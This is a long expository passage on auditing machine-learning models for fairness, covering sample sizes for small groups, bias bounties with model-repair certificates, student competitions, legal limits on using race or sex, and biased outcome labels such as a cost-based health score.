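A small group often has too few members for an auditor to prove that a model serves it badly. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups formed by combining a modest list of European categories. Testing just 50 labelled cases from each group would require about 130,000 cases.

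They compare two starting assumptions. An optimist treats a model as fair until the data prove otherwise, and a pessimist treats it as unfair until the data prove that it performs well enough. Suppose a model must be right about at least 70 per cent of every group. Under their test, before any correction for multiple groups, these results leave the matter open:

| Members tested | Unfair on either assumption | Fair only to the optimist | Fair on either assumption |
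|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 or fewer right | 30 to 39 right | 40 or more right |
| 1,000 | 675 or fewer right | 676 to 723 right | 724 or more right |

If an audit counts a group as badly served only when the data prove it, a group with little data gets the same result as a group that the model serves well. Mahato and Dhungana avoid this by reporting a third verdict, "unresolved", when the data support neither conclusion. They warn that small groups will often receive it.

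### Sampling rare groups on purpose

An auditor can get more evidence about a small group by deliberately recruiting its members, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose the 10,000 holdout cases include 2,000 members of B instead of 200, and A and B do not overlap. The evidence for B rises from 4.2 standard errors to 13.4, while the evidence for A falls only from 1.6 to 1.5.

The auditor must then calculate w·Δ using the group's share of the population. B's weight is still 0.02, although B makes up 20 per cent of the sample. Using the sample share would make its weighted improvement ten times too large.

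Himmelreich and colleagues describe how this mistake gives developers an incentive to collect less data about a group. Suppose a model is correct for 15 per cent of a group and 85 per cent of people overall, and a rule multiplies this gap of 0.7 by the group's share of the data. With a share of 1 per cent, the result is 0.007. If the developer collects enough data to raise the share to 20 per cent, the result becomes 0.14 (the paper gives 0.014, a multiplication error), and the same model looks much less fair. Setting the weights from a census or customer records removes this incentive.

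deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, a paper from October 2026, works out what a guarantee for each group would cost a regulator. An overall guarantee can hide a great deal. If a regulator allows a failure rate of 5 per cent and a system fails for 2 per cent of most people, it can fail for half the members of a group and still comply, as long as the group makes up less than 6.25 per cent of the population.

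To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate within a group is below 5 per cent, a regulator needs a sample of at least 59 members with no failures. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the population and the auditor samples at random, finding 59 members takes about 5,900 cases. If 100 groups must be certified at once, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the 59 to 149 per group. Both numbers are minimums, because any failure in the sample means more cases are needed, and a system with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would get through 59 cases without a failure only 30 per cent of the time.

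deVadoss concludes that an overall audit of ordinary size is no evidence at all about a small group. That is true if the auditor records only the total. If the records show who belongs to the group, 10,000 cases include about 100 members, which is enough to detect a very high failure rate.

The hundredfold increase in sample size also depends on random sampling. deVadoss applies it to stratified audits too, but the increase comes from dividing by the group's share, which is unnecessary when an auditor can recruit members directly. If membership is on record, the auditor can select 59 members and collect only their outcomes. If it is not, the auditor must ask about 5,900 people whether they belong, but still needs outcomes for only 59. Since outcomes are usually the hardest data to obtain, because they may require waiting years or paying an expert, this can make a guarantee for a rare group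 practical.

Auditors may also be able to use data on people whose outcomes nobody has recorded. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that estimates the missing outcomes and calibrates those estimates using people with recorded outcomes. For a rare group, the calibration still requires enough members with recorded outcomes.

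## Whether repairing one group harms another, and what happened in trials

When a finding passes the holdout check, the developer still has to build it into the model. In the bias bounty paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues use the better model for members of the group and the old model for everyone else. If fₜ is the model after t repairs, the next accepted pair (g, h) changes it to

fₜ₊₁(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, and fₜ(x) if g(x) = 0.

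Each new rule goes on top of the earlier ones, so the model becomes an ordered list like Tosh and Hsu's. A person's prediction comes from the newest rule that applies to them, or from the original model if they belong to none of the groups. A program may check many rules for one person, but it runs only one model.

### How a later repair can undo an earlier one

When someone belongs to two groups with different rules, the newer rule applies. Suppose an income model predicts $40,000 for everyone. Nurses are 20 per cent of the population, part-time workers are 40 per cent, and half of the nurses work part-time. Nurses average $50,000 whatever their hours, other part-time workers average $20,000, and everyone else averages $40,000. One auditor submits a model that predicts $50,000 for nurses, and then another submits one that predicts $20,000 for part-time workers. The table gives the avoidable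 squared error after each step.

| Model | Nurses | Part-time workers | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.010 | 0.0325 | 0.014 |
| After the repair for nurses | 0 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| After the repair for part-time workers | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.009 |
| After sending nurses back to the second model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repair for part-time workers lowers the overall error by 0.003, which is above the threshold of 0.0008, so the developer accepts it. But part-time nurses, whose prediction was correct, now get one that is $30,000 too low. Nurses as a group now have more than four times the avoidable error they had before any repairs.

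### Sending a group back to its best earlier model

In this example the developer could put the nurses' model back on top. But if the whole model has improved for nurses since the nurses' model was added, for instance through a finding about senior nurses, this would override the improvement. Globus-Harris and colleagues instead compare the new model with every earlier version of the whole model on each group already in the list. If an earlier version does better on a group, the program treats the group and that version as a new submission.

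Here the best version for nurses is the one from just before the part-time repair. Its weighted improvement is 0.20 × 0.045 = 0.009, so the program accepts it and adds a rule that uses that version for all nurses. Part-time workers also gain, because part-time nurses get the right prediction again.

The earlier version remains as the lower part of the list, so the new rule only has to point to it. A back-pointer can raise another group's error, so the program repeats the comparison until no earlier version is better by enough to pass the check. The repetition must end because every back-pointer also lowers the overall error and counts towards the limit on accepted findings.

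The resulting guarantee is that, for every group g in the list, with weight w,

L(fₜ, g) ≤ min L(fₛ, g) + α/w, with the minimum over all earlier versions fₛ.

If an earlier version were better on g by more than α/w, its weighted improvement on g would exceed α, and the program would have accepted the pair. The proof allows for a small chance of error because the program works from a sample. The comparisons also make the holdout data somewhat less reliable. There can be up to 8/α³ comparisons, but the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With 10,000 submissions and a threshold of 0.05, the requirement rises from 6.7 million cases to about 7.7 million.

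The allowance α/w is large for small groups. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold α to 0.0005 and accepts the finding for group B, whose error falls from 0.080 to 0.050. Group B has a weight of 0.02, so its allowance is 0.025, and later repairs could raise its error to 0.075 without triggering a back-pointer. The organisers of the 2023 income competition were stricter and repaired any rise in a listed group's error on the holdout data.

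The guarantee covers only groups that somebody has submitted and the developer has accepted. A group that nobody has submitted can lose accuracy with every repair, and so can part of an accepted group, such as male nurses. Anyone who notices the loss can submit the group together with an earlier version of the model, but the finding still has to exceed the threshold.

### The census experiments

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method on 2018 census data from four states. The models predicted employment in New York (196,966 people), income in Oregon (21,918), health insurance coverage in Texas (98,927) and travel time to work in Florida (88,070). Each started as a decision tree with a single split. For each of eleven groups in turn (six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands), the researchers then trained a tree up to ten levels deep on the group's members and submitted it.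 They used 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent to decide which trees to accept.

Once a group was in the list, its error on that 20 per cent did not rise. This is weak evidence that the method works on new people, because the program used the same data to decide which repairs and back-pointers to accept. The frequent need for back-pointers is more informative, because without them later repairs would have undone earlier ones, even in ordinary census data with at most eleven familiar groups.

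In one New York run, the back-pointers always returned young people to the tree trained on young people. Black residents, Native residents and those in the "some other race" category ended up with the model as it stood after its sixth repair, made for older people. That version was more accurate for each of these groups than the tree trained on its members alone. So a separate model is not always the best way to serve a group, even one as large as Black New Yorkers, who contributed about 19,000 training cases.

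Most groups also improved before their own turn came. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention one exception, Oregon's Native residents, a category that included Pacific Islanders. The error for this group rose considerably when the program added models for young and middle-aged people, before anyone had submitted Native residents as a group. The guarantee permits this kind of harm. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the data included only 552 Native residents, with about 110 in the part used for checking.

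The order of the groups also mattered. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the New York experiment twice, changing only the order of the groups, and the program accepted different sets of groups. The final error rates differed by only 0.0004 overall, but by 0.045 for middle-aged people and 0.065 for Black residents. The researchers describe the results of the two runs as quite similar, but the difference for Black residents is six or seven mistakes per hundred people.

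The guarantee allows this because it compares a model only with its own earlier versions. A developer could correct the problem by running the repairs in several orders and submitting the resulting models against one another. Black residents were 12.2 per cent of the New York data, so the model that served them better would have a weighted improvement of about 0.008 over the other, enough to pass most of the thresholds discussed so far.

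### The class trial of 2022

In spring 2022, 83 undergraduates in a course on ethical algorithm design at the University of Pennsylvania tried to find certificates. The course required only introductory programming. The students formed 36 teams, and each team worked on one of two census prediction tasks. Each had its own copy of a model, so no team built on another's work. They could search however they liked.

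One of the most successful teams cut its error rate from 0.2796 to 0.1668 with fifteen repairs. The first two, for men and for women, together covered everybody, so they amounted to replacing a weak starting model. The team found five of its fifteen groups by hand, including the first three, and the other ten automatically. Many of the later groups were occupations, such as estate agents and office clerks, and the last came from a program trained to predict where the model went wrong.

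Nearly all the best teams mixed the two approaches. A typical team had a program scan the features for values where the model did badly, then trained new models on the people with those values. Teams that relied on algorithms alone did less well. Globus-Harris and colleagues present these as informal observations. Students also saw their scores on the holdout data, even for rejected submissions, without the safeguards against overfitting that the paper recommends. This weakens all the trial's figures.

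### The income competition of 2023

A year later, 139 graduate and undergraduate students took part in the competition that has supplied many of the examples so far. They formed 45 teams according to the paper's text, or 46 according to its abstract. This time all the teams could repair one shared model, and the program also tested each submission on that team's own model. The students' grades depended mainly on their team's own model and on a report about their methods.

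The teams made 6,914 submissions, 3,137 of them from one team that had automated a brute-force search. Globus-Harris and colleagues left that team out of most of their analysis. The team seems to have contributed one of the twenty repairs to the shared model.

The table compares the shared model with four of the teams' own. The figures are typical errors in dollars.

| Model | Accepted repairs | Error on data that decided acceptance | Error on final test data |
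|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 20 | $16,900 | $17,010 |
| Team 21 | 18 | $16,948 | $17,012 |
| Team 14 | 11 | $16,977 | $17,028 |
| Team 10 | 6 | $16,998 | $17,039 |
| Team 39 | 35 | $16,968 | $17,039 |

The shared model beat every team's own model, and Globus-Harris and colleagues say it did so because it combined work from several teams. But its lead over the best team on the final test was only $1.83 before rounding. If the two models' predictions typically differed by $1,000, chance alone would produce a gap of about $4 among the 73,000 people in the test. The lead was $48 on the acceptance data, but the repairs had been chosen partly using those data. A fairer test of pooling would compare the shared model with a plain average of the teams' models, since competitors on platforms such as Kaggle often combine their entries that way.

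There is also little evidence that specialising in particular groups helps. Team 10 came fifth among the teams, $26 behind the leader, even though every accepted repair to its own model was for the whole population. Team 39, which made 35 repairs, had nearly the same result.

The evidence for back-pointers is better. Some late repairs replaced the shared model for everybody because they lowered the overall error. Each triggered back-pointers because an earlier model was still more accurate for some group in the list. Without back-pointers, those groups would have received less accurate predictions. Globus-Harris and colleagues add that some groups' errors changed a good deal over the competition even though the overall error barely changed.

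The leading models also made very different predictions for many individuals, despite their similar accuracy. A person's predicted income could therefore depend heavily on which team's model an employer or lender adopted.

#### Where the students looked

About 85 per cent of the teams used what they knew about society to choose groups. Of the 821 submissions that used race, 327 selected African Americans, and 96 per cent of the submissions that used sex selected women. The students wrote in their reports that discrimination might have led to unequal pay in these groups.

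Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a model can predict accurately for a group that is paid less. If women earn less than men in the same jobs and the training data contain plenty of both, an ordinary model learns the difference and correctly predicts lower incomes for women. An auditor has to look for groups where the model has missed a pattern, and those may not be the groups that society treats worst.

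Some submissions contained simple mistakes. Of the 222 that covered the whole population, 42 did so through long logical conditions that happened to include everyone, for example by accepting either sex. Another 95 submissions, from 22 teams, used the question about hearing difficulty, and all of them selected people without hearing difficulty instead of people with it. The census codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2, which the students may have misread. Even a large number of auditors can miss a group if they all make the same mistake.

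#### Running other people's code

The check has to run each submitted model on the organisers' computer, so any malicious code in a submission could run there too. Students uploaded their models to cloud storage and sent the links through GitHub, a site for sharing software. The system scanned each model in an isolated environment with no internet access before testing it. The researchers accept that this does not remove the risk, and advise organisers of public contests to make participants sign a legal agreement.

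The team with the automated search accidentally caused the worst disruption by sending so many submissions that other teams had to wait in a long queue. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend daily and total limits on submissions, which would also reduce overfitting to the holdout data. In addition, the security check often rejected harmless models that students had built with a different software version. Organisers can avoid this by giving every participant the same software environment.

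Nobody earned money in either trial, so neither is evidence of how people would behave if they were paid for their findings. The 2023 researchers also stress that they ran only one competition, on tabular data in which groups are easy to define.

### Bounties that do not require a better model

Companies and public bodies have run programmes that pay for reports of bias, but in a much looser format. For *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) searched for such programmes in November 2024 and found five, all run by American organisations as contests with a deadline.

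| Organiser | Year | Task | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Document harms from a program that crops photographs | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | Build a model that labels skin tone, gender and age in artificial faces | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Get biased answers from a language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Test clients' language models in private | Vary with severity |
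| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Three contests, on language models, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 each |

Users complained that Twitter's program for choosing which part of a photograph to show in previews favoured white faces. The company studied the problem itself and partly withdrew the program. It then published the code and held a contest, announced as the first in the industry, that gave the public one week to find other harms (Twitter, 2021). According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winner found that the program favoured faces that were slim, young and light-skinned, with stereotypically feminine features. Other prize-winners found that it was biased against people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script.

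These findings could not have been expressed as certificates of suboptimality, because no record exists of the correct way to crop a photograph, so there is no outcome y to measure errors against. Open-ended contests don't require such an outcome, so they can cover insults, stereotypes and other harms that are not mistakes in prediction. For example, the winner of the Defense Department's contest found that a language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat senior officers as men.

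However, an open-ended report does not come with a repair, and people have to judge it. Twitter had four judges for roughly thirty entries, whereas the 2023 competition's program handled nearly seven thousand. Human judges also have to decide how much the size of a group should count. Twitter gave higher scores to harms that affected more users. Kucenko and colleagues report that the Algorithmic Justice League criticized this for discouraging people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The product w·Δ has the same drawback.

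AI Village, a group that helped Twitter run its contest, says that a true bounty programme has to justify its refusals, whereas the organisers of a competition like Twitter's owe the losers no explanation once they have awarded the prizes. A bounty based on certificates has a clear reason to refuse a submission if the weighted improvement is too small, but it has to keep the size of the improvement secret to protect the holdout data.

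Both formats favour people with technical skills. Four of the five programmes that Kucenko and colleagues examined were open to the public, yet most of the known winners had quantitative backgrounds. Ordinary users can find biases if the task suits them. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which non-experts wrote prompts for generative AI tools, and identified reproducible biases in eight categories. For certificates, the bias bounty paper suggests software that would let a user mark some people whom the model predicts badly. The software would then try to train both the group rule and the better model automatically.

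When Kucenko and colleagues searched, Twitter was the only company that had held a public bias bounty on its own AI product, and it had held just one. The deterrents they list include the work of checking reports and the fear that a bounty looks like an admission of bias. A company that runs its own bounty also controls what happens to the findings. Participants in a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties saw this as a conflict of interest and wanted affected communities to own the bounties instead.

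### Choosing a person's model by race or sex

If a repair is for women, the developer has to know each person's sex to choose which model to use. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Beyond the Frontier*, a summary of the bias bounty paper, warns that this may break American law against disparate treatment. Many fairness methods use race or sex as an input, but Balakrishnan thinks the legal risk is greater here because group membership determines which model is used.

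*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) describes two legal concepts. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which includes decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect of a practice that looks neutral. A developer who repairs a model to avoid disparate impact may seem to commit disparate treatment.

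Lending provides a real example of the conflict. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform whose model used neither race nor gender. Loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable if the platform had judged risk accurately, but loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

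The platform did not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but Coots and colleagues say doing so would violate fair-lending law. They also had to infer borrowers' race and gender, largely from names, because lenders may not collect this information.

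In this case, a certificate for women would lower their interest rates, while one for Black borrowers would raise theirs. The second repair would make predictions about Black borrowers more accurate but leave them worse off, so the argument that a group wants accurate predictions about itself does not support it. Anyone who audits a lending model has to consider both whether a prediction is better and what the lender will do with it.

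#### What the law may allow

Some legal scholars think the objection reads the law too strictly. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that disparate treatment depends on intent, and that equating it with the use of a protected characteristic in an algorithm is highly contestable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that using race to decide which other factors an algorithm should consider is not necessarily disparate treatment. A repair that weighs work history differently for women seems close to what she describes, but one that adds a fixed amount to every woman's score would be harder to defend on this ground.

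On the other side, the US Supreme Court found disparate treatment when a city abandoned a round of promotions because it feared a disparate impact claim but lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost. Some researchers infer that the law may forbid developers to correct a biased algorithm after the event. A validated certificate is evidence that the model predicts a group worse than it could, but it does not by itself establish that the developer would be liable for disparate impact.

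Whether a repair is lawful also depends on the characteristic that defines the group and on who makes the repair. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that American courts apply different levels of scrutiny to race, gender and sexual orientation, and apply the strictest to government use of racial classifications, even when the aim is to reverse past discrimination. A repair that a private hospital could make for older patients might therefore be unlawful if a public agency made it for a racial group.

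Rules that leave out race and sex can still treat people differently by race or sex, because other features can reveal them. For example, a rule about occupation and working hours might select almost only women. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) makes this point about models that work from photographs. It argues that denying that such a model can treat people differently by race or sex amounts to denying that anyone can discriminate based on appearance.

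#### When using the characteristic is fair to the group

In medicine, developers often use sex, age or race openly, and the patient usually benefits from an accurate prediction. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions that such a model should meet. Let h₀ be a model trained without the characteristic, and let h_g be the personalised model's predictions for people who report belonging to group g. Then for every group g and every other group g′,

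L(h_g, g) ≤ L(h₀, g) and L(h_g, g) ≤ L(h_g′, g).

No group should do better by withholding the information or by pretending to belong to another group. A model can easily break these conditions. In data on 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex lowered the overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent, but raised it from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent for men under 30. The model could only add one fixed amount for sex and another for age, so it could not represent a risk specific to a combination of the two.

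Suriyakumar and colleagues tested models on six clinical datasets. In four of them, the most common type of model had a significantly higher error rate for at least one group than the conditions allow. Changing the type of model could help one group and harm another. In one dataset of heart patients, a change that removed the problem for older men created one for older women. The researchers propose giving each group whichever of several models is most accurate for it.

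A list of repairs already works this way. If the original model ignores sex and race, a repair for a group enters the list only if it improves on that model for the group, which is the first condition. If a group would do better with predictions meant for another group, an auditor can submit the group and those predictions as a certificate. The list therefore protects each group more than adding race or sex as an ordinary input would, though for small groups only up to the allowance α/w.

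A more accurate model can still raise ethical concerns. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that race in a medical model may stand in for poverty or poor access to care. Using it can make a difference in health look like a fixed fact about a group and discourage people from dealing with its causes. They would include race only where there is evidence that it helps. It did not help in a model of deaths among 2,066 patients with kidney injury, where they found that using race raised the error rate for Black men by 2.7 percentage points.

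A developer who is not allowed to choose models by race or sex can still use a certificate to investigate. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied could examine why women repay more reliably than its model predicts, and look for a lawful feature that explains the difference. It could then run the same holdout check on a model that uses that feature but not gender.

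## Whether accuracy on the recorded data is the right standard

All three views of what an audit should require rely on comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. A model can therefore meet any of these standards and still treat people unfairly, because the outcomes may measure the wrong thing or the data may leave some people out. The recorded features may also describe one group much better than another.

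### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so many systems use a commercial score to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

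Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Medical tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

The reason was that the developer had chosen cost as the outcome to predict. The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict what their care would cost the following year. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, jobs and childcare that make it hard to attend appointments, low trust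 in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

The score predicted cost well for both races. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients cost $34,059.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. However, the simulation used the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and these changed selection less than the simulation did. The table describes the patients in the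 top 3 per cent of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Optum, the company behind the score, called the conclusions misleading. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, it said that the score was only one of many inputs and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. According to the hospital's records, 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled with doctors' input were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

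The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, and the new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

### Why an audit could pass this model

Let y be a patient's need and y′ the recorded outcome, here cost, with both in dollars. The model's bias on a group is then the sum of two parts:

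E[f(x) − y | g(x) = 1] = E[f(x) − y′ | g(x) = 1] + E[y′ − y | g(x) = 1].

An auditor who has only cost data can measure the first part, the score's bias on cost. The second part is the gap between cost and need, which does not depend on the model. If need means what the health system spends on equally sick white patients, this gap is about −$1,801 for Black patients. The score could have no bias on cost and still understate their need by that amount.

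An audit that measured the score's squared error in predicting cost would have found little to correct. Suppose the score was too low for every Black patient by $152, the difference between the races at the median. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the records, so adding $152 to each of their scores would reduce the overall mean squared error by 0.119 × 152², or about 2,750 squared dollars. If the typical error were $10,000, that would be a reduction of about 0.003 per cent.

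The same audit would reject a helpful repair. Suppose an auditor submitted a model that added $1,801 to the prediction for every Black patient. If the original model predicted Black patients' costs without bias, this would raise the mean squared error of those predictions by 1,801², or about 3.2 million squared dollars. As Modenesi and colleagues observe, an audit against costs alone could not have revealed the problem.

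Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the records but 17.7 per cent of those selected, so the selection rate for white patients was 0.63 times the rate for Black patients. Anyone who applied the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the score disadvantaged white patients, and equalising the selection rates would have given Black patients fewer places.

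*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a lending simulation with a biased outcome measure. Fairness constraints that depended on the biased outcome failed. Equalising the rate of favourable predictions, which does not use the outcome, removed the disparities completely, but only because the simulation added a simple constant bias to the outcome.

### When an accepted repair makes predictions worse

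If the target is wrong, a repair can do harm even when the certificate is valid. Suppose a court wants to know who will reoffend but has records only of arrests. Two equally large groups have the same arrest history. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where 40 per cent of the group will reoffend and the police will arrest 30 per cent. The other lives in a lightly policed neighbourhood, where 50 per cent will reoffend and the police will arrest 20 per cent. The first group reoffends less because, under heavier policing, fewer offences produce the same arrest record.

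The existing model ignores the neighbourhood and predicts 25 per cent for everyone. An auditor submits a model that predicts 30 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second.

| Model | Avoidable squared error against arrests | Avoidable squared error against reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Different prediction for each neighbourhood | 0 | 0.0500 |

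The weighted improvement on the recorded data is 0.0025, about three times the income developer's threshold of 0.0008. But the error measured against what the court wants to know rises by 0.0075.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general formula for this effect. Let f be the best predictor of the recorded outcome y′ from the features x, and let h be the best predictor from x and an additional feature z. Let Δ′ be the amount by which h reduces the squared error against y′. When h replaces f, the squared error against the true outcome y changes by

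Δ′ − 2 · E[Cov(h, y | x)],

where the covariance measures whether, among people with the same x, those with higher predictions from h also have higher true outcomes. To see why, write h − y as (h − f) + (f − y) and square it. The square of the first bracket averages to Δ′. Among people with the same x, h averages f, so the cross term averages to −2 times the covariance.

In the arrest example, the covariance is −0.0025, so the true error rises by 0.0025 + 0.0050 = 0.0075. If the covariance is zero or negative, the true error rises by at least as much as the recorded error falls.

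Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested this on synthetic data from the care-management study. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

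Their evidence about crime is less conclusive. They used real records of 25,918 felony arrest cases but had to simulate reoffending, because nobody records all the crimes people commit. Adding the neighbourhood helped or harmed the predictions depending on the relationship they assumed between neighbourhood and crime, and more arrest records could not show which assumption was right.

### How to check a target

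The most direct evidence comes from measuring the true outcome better for a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this where measuring it for everyone would cost too much. Even a sample too small to train a new model may be large enough to compare existing ones. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a racially balanced set of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available care-management data, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as prediction targets. It reports that this sample size is enough to identify the least biased of the three.

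A replacement target can also be flawed. A chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see doctors may look healthier than they are. Blood tests for a random sample of patients, including those who seldom visit, would show how many conditions the records miss.

Some researchers try to find biased labels without any correct ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for groups in which a model's predictions often disagree with human annotations of images. The method works when the bias is moderate, but it becomes less sensitive when the model learns the annotators' systematic errors, because predictions and annotations then agree. The paper therefore treats frequent disagreement as a sign of possible bias and uses a small set of clean labels to confirm it. Such a method would have difficulty with the care-management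 score, which predicted costs well for both races.

### People missing from the data

Suppose an income survey covers only market traders with a fixed stall, who earn $40,000 on average. It misses an equal number of street traders, who earn $15,000 on average. A model that predicts $40,000 for all traders has no bias in the survey data. In the real population, its predictions are on average $25,000 too high for street traders and $12,500 too high for traders overall.

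No auditor can find this error in the survey or in the holdout data, which come from the same survey. An auditor could bring new data on street traders, but Globus-Harris and colleagues explain that the developer has no holdout data of its own from the new source, and so can't tell a real failure from a set of cases that the auditor picked to make the model look bad. An independent random sample of street traders, with their incomes, would show whether the failure is real.

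A test sample that includes a group missing from the training data might show that the model serves that group well. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed disadvantaged groups from the training data in eight comparisons but kept them in the test data. Among people with a favourable outcome, they measured the gap between groups in the share the model identified correctly. Removing a group entirely widened this gap significantly in only two comparisons, and narrowed it in one.

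Biased labels did more damage than under-representation. In data on who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.08. It rose to only 0.09 when the researchers removed 80 per cent of the women from the training data, but to 0.21 when they kept all the women and relabelled a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners. In six of the eight comparisons with labels this biased, training without the disadvantaged group gave a smaller gap than training with it, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

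Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for some of their datasets, such as one on reoffending. The experiment also depended on having members of the missing group to test. A developer with no women in the training or holdout data could not have detected the gap.

### Features that describe one group poorly

Recorded features can predict well for one group and badly for another even when the target is right and the data include everyone. For example, even the best possible predictor has a squared error of 0.09 on the market traders who are equally likely to earn $10,000 or $70,000, compared with 0.0025 on office clerks.

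Now suppose that group C consists of traders, half of whom own their stalls and half of whom rent. Nine in ten owners earn $70,000 and the rest earn $10,000, while for renters the proportions are reversed. The best predictions are then $64,000 for owners and $16,000 for renters. The squared error within each half is

0.9 × 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.0324.

The typical error on group C falls from $30,000 to $18,000. Group C has a weight of 0.05, so its weighted improvement is 0.05 × (0.09 − 0.0324) = 0.0029, more than three times group A's. But as long as nobody records who owns a stall, no auditor can submit this model, and group C has no certificate.

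Testing the new feature would require few people. The developer could ask one sample of traders about ownership to estimate the two averages, then test the new predictions on 100 others. The expected improvement would be nearly seven standard errors.

### Whether persistent error shows that better data are needed

Globus-Harris and colleagues reply that error points to poor data if it persists after many auditors have tried to reduce it. This works fairly well for group C, because its high error is visible and repeated failure to reduce it makes poor training a less likely explanation. But the failure does not show that a better feature exists, since some outcomes may depend on chance events that nobody could record beforehand. It is also weak evidence if the auditors all overlooked the same thing, as the 22 student teams did when they misread the hearing question. Collecting a promising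 feature for a sample of the group is a better test than further auditing.

The reply does not cover the street traders or the care-management patients. The street traders are not in the data, so no errors are recorded for them. For the patients, the score's errors in predicting cost did not reveal the racial difference in illness. In both cases, more auditors would only make the model look more reliable.

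Certificates work with any outcome, so an organiser who recorded illness could run the same contest against illness, and this would have exposed the score's fault. But someone must first decide to change the outcome, and the acceptance rule cannot help with that decision because it compares two models on one target. It cannot compare a smaller error on cost with a smaller error on illness.

Even if a developer collects more data, the group may not benefit. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from each of twelve American hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. On average, the best choice of additional hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. The median change was a 0.6-point gain. Each test used only 400 patients,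 so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

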